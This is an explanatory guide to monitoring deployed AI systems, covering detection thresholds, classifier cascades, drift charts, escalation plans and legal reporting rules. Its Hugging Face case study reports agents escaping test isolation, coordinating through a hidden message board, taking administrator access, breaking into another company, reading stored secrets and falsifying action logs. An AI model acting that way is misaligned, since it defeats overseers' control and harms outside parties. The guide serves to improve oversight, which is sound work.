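Suppose a review costs the shop $5 of staff time and a missed dangerous conversation costs $2,500, or 500 times as much. The threshold is 1 ÷ 501, or about a 0.2% probability of danger, so staff should review a case even if it is 99% likely to be harmless. The 10,000 alerts from the first check have an average probability of 0.095%, which is too low to justify a review, but the 109 that remain after the second check average 7.9%, well above the threshold.

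Nobody knows m exactly, but a team can use the formula to calculate the m its current threshold implies. A team that reviews only cases with a probability above 5% is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a needless review. If a miss could mean a leak of every customer's records, that threshold is probably too high.

The formula requires a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Scores learned from such a mixture suit traffic in which half of all requests are harmful, where a score of 90% would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. The shop has 100,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, so the same score would mean odds of 9 to 100,000, or a probability of 0.009%. A conversation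 would need a score of about 99.5% to reach the 0.2% threshold.

Weights on error rates can mislead in a similar way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) sets thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. Because the weights apply to rates and harmful requests are rare, a single miss can count far more than a single false alarm on an ordinary request, even though misses have a tenth of the weight. At the shop, one percentage point of false positives is 10,000 conversations a day, while ten percentage points of misses is one conversation. These weights would count the two equally, making one miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

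The threshold also depends on the response to the alert, because c differs between responses. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing before the suspicion is resolved makes sense if a needless pause does much less harm than a missed violation.

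### When reviewers can't keep up

The cost rule assumes that the shop can hire as many reviewers as the rule requires. Suppose the shop ranks the conversations flagged by the first check according to their probability of being dangerous:

| Conversations | Probability that each is dangerous | Dangerous ones expected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Next 90 | 4% | 3.6 |
| Next 300 | 0.25% | 0.75 |
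| Remaining 9,600 | About 0.002% | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.2%, staff should review the top 410 conversations, which contain about nine of the ten dangerous ones. If they have time for only 60 a day, they should review the top 60, where they can expect to find six or seven dangerous ones. If they reviewed 60 of the 410 in order of arrival, they would find one or two a day.

The shop's real threshold is then 4% instead of 0.2%, regardless of its written policy. Each of the next 50 conversations carries an expected loss of $100 (4% of $2,500) and would cost $5 to review. Another reviewer could read those 50 for $250 a day and find two dangerous conversations that would otherwise cost the shop $5,000. This assumes that she recognises them, which becomes less likely if she has too many to read.

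A team can also set the threshold according to how much it can review. *Escalate or Close* (2026) describes a system that screens web traffic for attacks, with the threshold set so that 5% of a sample of harmless traffic exceeded it. On new harmless traffic, the system escalated between 4.2% and 5.5%. For the shop, 5% would be 50,000 conversations a day, which a second model could review but people could not.

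A limit of 100 false alerts a day corresponds to 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 harmless conversations, the shop should expect only one to score above the matching threshold, so it would be setting the threshold from a single case. It would need a sample of about a million to set it from 100 cases. A threshold based on a false-alert limit also ignores what a miss costs, so the shop should compare it with the threshold from the cost rule.

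### Passing cases from cheap detectors to expensive ones

Having a strong model review a conversation costs far less than having a person read it, so the threshold for using the model should be lower. If the model costs the shop one cent per conversation, the cost rule gives a threshold of about 1 in 250,000. Conversations that the first check flags are well above this threshold, and those it clears, at about 1 in 2,000,000, are well below it. Engineers use the term "cascade" for an arrangement in which a cheap detector passes some cases to an expensive one.

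Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that its first stage can afford more false positives because it only passes the request on, and the user doesn't get a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the share of harmless requests that stage 1 passes on. They leave harmful requests out of the calculation because these are too rare to affect the cost. In their tests, the best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as running the strongest classifier on everything, with little loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They attribute this to the two stages making independent errors, which meant the first stage removed many conversations that the second would have wrongly flagged.

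In one of Anthropic's later systems, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. It accounted for 77% of the total compute because it ran on all traffic. Anthropic therefore replaced it with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. The probe passes on about 5.5% of live traffic, for which the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the second-stage classifier's (45%).

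The probe scores every token, so a long answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm. During training, Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd score can't get the whole answer flagged.

The second stage examines only what the first stage passes on, so the cascade can't catch attacks that the first stage misses. *Escalate or Close* gives an example with a kind of web attack that was missing from the training data. The main detector escalated 99% of these attacks when it examined all traffic. The cascade escalated 79% when a small language model first selected the top 20% of traffic, and 19% when a simpler text model made the selection. A team should therefore set the first threshold for high sensitivity and rely on the second stage to remove false positives.

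A first stage can also decide the clear cases, whether that means clearing or flagging them. Kramár and colleagues used a probe that cleared requests scoring below one threshold, flagged those above a higher one, and passed the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They got their lowest error by passing on about 8% of cases. They report that such a cascade could outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but their error bars are wide, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

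In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a wider band between the thresholds sends more cases to the second stage, which increases running time and reduces misses. The paper gives the example of a classifier with a decision threshold of 0.15. With a margin of 0.05 on either side, the second stage receives only borderline cases, those scoring from 0.10 to 0.20. With a margin of 0.15, it receives every case scoring from 0 to 0.30, including the many that are almost certainly harmless, and it then takes up most of the running time.

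### Published error rates

Anthropic has published refusal rates on live traffic for four versions of its weapons classifiers:

| System | Requests refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 |

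The last row comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic calls its 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a 2025 test. But a later version of the original design, shown in the table's first row, refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop doesn't come from the new design. The saving in computing is clearer. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the original.

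These figures are close to false positive rates, because harmful requests are presumably a tiny part of the traffic. At 0.05%, the shop would still have 500 flagged conversations a day, of which at most 10 would be real. The share of harmful requests that the classifiers miss is harder to establish. Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 test exchanges designed to obtain dangerous information succeeded against Anthropic's best probe, but the rate for real users may differ.

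Kramár and colleagues give both kinds of error for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks:

| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short harmful requests missed | Longer harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% |
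| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |

The probe did about as well as the language models on short requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. The largest and most expensive judge, Pro, missed more than Flash did. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

All four detectors flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary requests, so a false positive rate measured on one operator's traffic may not apply to another's. If security questions make up 1% of an operator's harmless traffic, Flash would wrongly flag about 0.4% of that traffic. If they make up 50%, as they might on a service for security engineers, Flash would wrongly flag about 7%.

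Companies sometimes publish a monitor's sensitivity without its false positive rate. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI reported that the misuse monitor for its 2025 agent had a sensitivity of 84% on one test set. That figure is hard to use without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a monitor can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything.

### Signals that build up over time

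Many alerts depend on a count or rate over days instead of a score for one conversation. Suppose the shop's automatic grader checks 20,000 conversations a day and normally marks 100 as bad, give or take ten. The shop wants to know if the daily average rises to 110. An alert on any day above 130 would give a false alarm about once every 600 days but take an average of 36 days to detect the rise.

A CUSUM chart, which uses the cumulative-sum method described earlier, is faster. Each day, the shop calculates:

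S = max(0, yesterday's S + x − k)

Here x is the day's count of bad conversations, and k is a reference value, 105, halfway between the normal average and the average the shop wants to detect. The alert fires when S exceeds a limit, h. If the counts on five days are 108, 97, 112, 115 and 109, S starts at 0 and moves to 3, 0, 7, 17 and 21. The last three days together start to look suspicious, though none of the five is unusual by itself.

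The choice of h determines both how often the chart gives a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real rise:

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 100 days | 6 days |
| 40 | About 300 days | 8 days |
| 50 | About 800 days | 10 days |

Raising the limit by 10 delays detection by two days but cuts false alarms by nearly two thirds. A fault that causes a rise from 100 to 110 means 500 extra bad conversations a day across all the shop's traffic. Choosing a limit of 50 instead of 30 would therefore delay detection by four days and allow about 2,000 more bad conversations each time such a fault occurs, but it would reduce false alarms from three or four a year to one every two years. The shop would probably accept this for return deadlines but not for allergies. Feng and colleagues likewise write that teams put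 much more emphasis on speed where errors have severe consequences, as in health care, to limit how many people a faulty model affects.

These intervals assume that the count varies only by chance. If customers ask harder questions at weekends, S will rise every weekend, so the shop should use a separate normal average for those days.

As with drift tests, the more charts the shop runs, the more false alarms it will get. If it tests 500 features of its traffic daily at the 1% level, it should expect about five false alarms a day. If the features vary independently, fewer than one day in 100 will pass without any.

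The shop can instead test each feature at the 0.002% level (1% divided by 500), which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 1%. But a feature then has to move about 4.3 standard deviations from its normal value to raise an alert, instead of 2.6, so the shop will miss smaller changes. Feng and colleagues raise the same problem for checking a model separately on each group of patients. The hospital has to correct for the number of groups, and they find it unclear how well the corrected tests would detect real declines. The hospital may also have to delay the model's release to collect enough data to set each group's threshold. Dropping features that have never predicted harm is often better than correcting for 500 tests, and the harmful-shift tests described earlier can help identify those features.

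### Keeping a threshold valid

A threshold is specific to the model and traffic it was chosen for. Anthropic set the thresholds for two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

The difference can be much larger. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short requests and then tested them on requests averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One design wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short requests and 82% of ordinary long ones. If the shop used that probe and began letting customers upload long documents, false alerts would overwhelm its reviewers on the first day.

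Planted test cases show whether the detector still catches dangerous conversations. The shop could write 200 such conversations and run them through the detector every week. If it flags 190, the shop can be fairly confident that the detector's sensitivity on such cases is between 91% and 98%. If it flagged 19 out of 20, the range would be from 75% to almost 100%, so a small set could hide a serious decline. The shop should keep these cases out of the data it uses to train the detector or choose the threshold. Even then, the cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of danger that somebody thought of.

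To find others, staff have to audit conversations that the detector did not flag. If they read only flagged conversations, they can calculate the detector's precision but not its sensitivity. Feng and colleagues describe the same problem, called verification bias, in medicine, where a patient's test result can affect whether she gets the biopsy that would show if the test was right.

A purely random audit finds rare harm too slowly. The shop's two checks miss one or two dangerous conversations a day out of almost a million. Staff who read 1,000 unflagged conversations a day at random would find one about every two years. If they instead read 1,000 a day from the roughly 9,900 that the first check flagged and the second cleared, they would find one about every ten days. They should focus on this group but still read some conversations that both checks cleared, because about a third of the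 misses are there. When the shop estimates the total number of misses, it has to give more weight to those found in the group that staff sampled less heavily.

The shop should recalibrate whenever it changes the main model, the detector or the detector's instructions. A probe needs particular care because it reads the internal numbers of one model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, even retraining the same kind of probe from a different random starting point changed its error rate, so they trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. A new main model can also make misbehaviour harder to see, as happened with Astra's written reasoning, so the sensitivity measured on the old model would probably be too high for the new one.

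Before releasing a new model version, the shop can recalibrate in three steps:

1. Run the new version on a large stored sample of ordinary questions and score the resulting conversations with the detector.
2. Choose the threshold that gives a number of alerts the reviewers can handle.
3. Run the planted cases at that threshold and compare the share caught with the old version's.

The third step is necessary because the first two can keep the number of alerts steady while sensitivity falls. If the detector used to catch 190 of the 200 planted cases and now catches 150, the team has to improve the detector, hire more reviewers or delay the release.

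There is no settled answer on how often to repeat these checks when nothing has obviously changed. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring schedule as an open question, along with how much of the monitoring people should verify by hand. A sensible minimum is to repeat the checks whenever the number of alerts rises or falls and nobody can explain why.

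## Who receives the alert and who may act on it

An accurate alert is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened at Target. The person who receives it may misjudge it or lack the power to stop the system. An escalation plan specifies who receives each alert, how soon they must respond, what they may do, and what happens if nobody answers.

### What an escalation plan contains

Suppose the shop writes this plan for its assistant and its agents:

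| Severity | Example | Who gets the alert | Time to respond | What that person may do alone | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent uses an administrator's key it was not given | On-call engineer and security team, by page | 5 minutes | Stop every agent and cancel the key | Software, which has already paused the agent, stops all agents with the same access |
| 2 | 15% of the assistant's answers are wrong | On-call engineer, by page | 15 minutes | Restore the previous version or send questions to staff | Software pages two more people in turn, then sends questions to staff |
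| 3 | Questions in Polish rise from 2% to 15% | The assistant's team, by ticket | Two working days | Review a sample of answers | The ticket goes to the team's manager |

The severity level depends on both confirmed harm and harm that could plausibly follow. For example, an agent with an administrator's key may not have touched any records yet. If the plan required proof of damage, the alert would wait in the ticket queue while the agent copied the customer database.

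The time limits depend on how fast harm accumulates. When 15% of answers are wrong, the assistant gives about 1,600 wrong answers in 15 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 180 actions in the same time, and any of them could delete the records.

Paging more people makes a response more likely. If each of three people responds to 90% of pages, and their absences are unrelated, all three miss only one page in 1,000. But a public holiday or a fault in the paging software can affect all three at once, so serious alerts also need a default action that the system takes automatically if nobody responds. This should be the least harmful action that someone can later reverse. For an agent, it is usually a pause. But switching off a hospital model that warns nurses about patients who are getting worse could be more dangerous than leaving it on with some errors.

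The plan should also name one person on each shift who makes the decision. When three teams receive the same page, each may assume that another is dealing with it. The decision-maker doesn't have to be the most expert person and can consult others, but she has to make the decision once time runs out.

One engineer should be able to stop an agent without asking anyone, because a needless pause usually does little harm. Restarting the agent exposes people to the danger again, so it should require approval from someone who has read the investigation's findings.

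### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had deliberately left out some of the safeguards it gives customers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

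The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. However, they could all reach an internal store of software packages. From May onwards, agents in several training runs and tests used this store to leave one another messages and to get onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when somebody noticed part of this:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Cause or impact | What OpenAI did |
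|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | Cause | The finding did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for ways to connect to other machines | Cause | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package store | Impact on OpenAI's own work; cause for outsiders | Responders found a compromise, took the store offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
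| 11–13 July | OpenAI's report mentions no alert during the intrusion | – | Nothing |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Cause | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The May signal was a staff observation, not an automated alert, but the same questions apply. For Hugging Face, every warning before 11 July was about a cause, because the intrusion had not yet harmed anyone there.

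Detection worked before the intrusion but failed during it. OpenAI had signals 46, 14 and 6 days before 11 July. After the tests resumed, the agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the next alert came eleven days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests.

Hugging Face discovered the impact on its own. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

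The main problem on 27 June seems to have been how responders interpreted the activity. A port sweep is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability, so on-call staff may have seen it as what the security analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study called a benign trigger, though OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. But the responders also found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so this showed that the isolation had failed, whatever they were using the board for. Tracing an alert to a test explains where the activity came from, but doesn't show that it is safe or permitted.

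The responders also didn't discover that agents had gained administrator access to the store on 26 June, the day before the alert. OpenAI found this out only after the outage.

On 5 July, the response was much firmer. Responders took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. One team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, but neither finding reached them. The leaders had good reason to repair the store, but if they had known the whole history, they would also have had reason to ask why agents kept looking for ways out of their tests.

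A simple remedy is to attach earlier alerts about the same system to each new one. The page on 5 July could then have listed the port sweep and the message board. This requires staff to record what they find even when they decide not to act, as well as informal observations like the one in May.

Who had the authority to act is harder to judge. According to the report, on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that stopping was not required, but it is unclear whether they could have stopped the test themselves. The report also doesn't identify who approved the restart or what evidence that person needed. On 5 July, responders could evidently take a shared service offline the same day, so a general lack of authority is unlikely to explain what happened.

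### What an earlier stop could have achieved

OpenAI's blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have". Neither document shows that stopping one test would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI did interrupt its cyber evaluations in early July, but agents found another way out as soon as the evaluations resumed.

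A response in May might have achieved more, because the research model was still in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. If the company had closed the message board and changed the training then, the model might not have learned to look for one. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated would be a better reason to stop a test than a port sweep, because it should almost never happen in a properly working test. The argument for stopping on 27 June is that a delay would have cost little compared with a break-in. Suppose a day's delay costs OpenAI $50,000 and a break-in at another company does $10 million of damage. By the cost rule used earlier for setting thresholds, staff should stop the test if the probability of a break-in is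 above about 0.5%. But if port sweeps set off an alert every day, stopping for each one would make it impossible to test hacking ability.

An outside investigation suggests how hard the responders' task was. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of agents' work from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A monitor that read their reasoning would therefore have had a great deal of evidence of the attack.

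Logs of the agents' actions were less dependable. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read these logs for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 records. These entries were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. An engineer who is paged about an agent should therefore check its actions against a second record that the agent can't change, such as the network's own log.

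The investigation took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 of computing credits, because people needed AI to help them read so much text. Nobody could have understood the incident that well within minutes of being paged. Escalation rules therefore have to specify what people do before they understand what is happening.

These findings don't show whether OpenAI handled its alerts well. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and almost all the records date from after the tests resumed. OpenAI is the only source for the account of the May and June signals.

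### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. Severe alerts page people at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment. They are expected to pause it unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 27 June, staff seem to have continued because they saw no need to stop, but under the new rule they would have needed evidence that continuing was safe.

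The 19 July alert fired at 12:03. Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If OpenAI had met both of its 30-minute limits, it would have paused the activity by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

However, staff would have had to know what to pause, and they connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. Finding everything also took time after the decision to stop. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it then found another copy, which it shut down on 29 July. The company is developing a tool that can halt tests by type of agent, task or workload, so that responders don't have to find each test individually.

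A time limit also doesn't determine what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June, someone could have dismissed the port sweep within five minutes as part of the test. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of triggers with a required response for each level of severity. The list will include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so the message board would qualify even if the agents were using it for something harmless. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or restart.

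OpenAI wants software to end the test if the people paged don't respond "within a short period of time". It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. In August 2026, OpenAI said several of these measures were still in development, and it has not published results showing how well they work.

An automatic default also has to cover the case where the monitor stops working and no alert arrives. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents disabled the tool, but an agent with those credentials might be able to. One safeguard is for the monitor to send a signal every minute to a separate system, which pauses the agents if the signal stops. The agents must have no access to that system.

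### When the person who can act is outside the company

A company can stop its own agent but has much less control over a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, according to DW. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained why the company banned the ChatGPT account linked to the B.C. mass shooter but did not refer it to the police. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should make a referral. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*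 (CP24, 2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that staff considered a referral at the time. CGTN (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees debated what to do.

The alert concerned a possible cause of harm and came almost eight months before the attack. Detection worked at first, and reviewers looked at the case, but they decided it fell short of the threshold for involving the only people who could have visited the user. A ban can prevent someone from planning violence with an AI system, but it doesn't remove a weapon or provide medical help.

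OpenAI's system for detecting banned users had also missed a second account belonging to the attacker, which the company discovered after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI reported this account to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary writes that the criteria are now more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

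This statement shows that the new rule would have led to a referral in one case that we now know ended in a massacre. O'Leary doesn't give the number of referrals before or after the change, so outsiders can't judge how many harmless people the company would also refer under the lower threshold. It is also unknown whether the police could have prevented the attack.

The letter gives no date for the work on the new criteria beyond "several months ago". If the criteria took effect before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have referred this account in time. A team that lowers a threshold should therefore re-examine the serious cases it closed under the old one.

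### The privacy argument against a lower threshold

O'Leary argues for caution mainly because OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of people who use ChatGPT responsibly. People tell a chat assistant things they would not tell the police. Someone may describe violence because she is writing a novel, is angry, or has frightening thoughts and wants help. If she expects to be reported to the police, she may stop asking for help. A police visit can also be frightening or dangerous.

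These harms grow quickly as the threshold falls, because few people who write about violence go on to attack anyone. Suppose 1% of the cases above some threshold involve a real plan, and the police can prevent one in ten of those attacks. Then 1,000 referrals would prevent one attack and send the police to 990 people who had no plan. At a lower threshold, where only 0.1% of cases involve a real plan, it would take 10,000 referrals to prevent one attack, and the police would visit 9,990 people who had no plan.

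The right threshold for a referral depends on how the police respond to it. Many people would accept 990 unnecessary phone calls to prevent a mass shooting, but fewer would accept 990 armed raids. An AI company can't control the response, but it can influence it by stating clearly how uncertain the evidence is. OpenAI has agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should speed up referrals and could make it easier to explain doubtful cases.

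The company also has options between a ban and a police referral. It can ask a clinician for a second opinion, direct the user to a local helpline, or watch for the user opening a new account. O'Leary's letter mentions a version of each. These steps are less intrusive than a police visit, so the company can set lower thresholds for them, but none is enough if an attack is imminent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reports.

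### When the law requires a report

Some incidents must also be reported to a regulator. Most legal reporting requirements resemble impact alerts because they apply only when harm has occurred, but a few cover hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Near misses don't count. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the Act does not require providers to report mere "incidents".

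The EU AI Act requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists shorter limits of ten days if someone may have died and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first.

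According to the law firm Freshfields, the European rules require an organisation that uses a high-risk system to take over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't reply within 24 hours.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

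*Article 55* covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including the most capable chat models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The code also allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

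It is unclear whether these rules cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market, also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and made its role public the next day.

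California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power, whether or not they have released them. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

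The fourth kind, a hazard, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face agents got round controls, and ExploitGym was not designed to make them do so. But the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer rather than people, so it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in the legal sense.

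New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours to file a report, which goes to a new office in New York's financial regulator.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | Harm or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, *Article 73* | National market surveillance authority | 15 days | Harm |
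| EU AI Act, *Article 55*, with the code of practice | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Harm, including serious security breaches |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Mostly harm; deception of the developer is a hazard |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Mostly harm, as in California |

Even if all of these rules had been in force, none would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because they concern harm or danger from AI systems and the danger here came from a user.

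The reporting deadlines affect how a company handles its alerts, though they are far too long to help anyone stop an agent. The European and Californian limits run from when the company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. Suppose an on-call engineer learns of a serious injury on 1 March and closes the alert, and the company's lawyers first hear of it on 20 March. A regulator could argue that the 15 days ended on 16 March. Under the escalation plan, any alert that might describe a reportable event should therefore go to the lawyers and the engineers at the same time.

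Authorities can also ask about alerts that no law required a company to report. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. A company in that position needs a record of who saw each alert, when, what they decided and why, even if they decided to do nothing.
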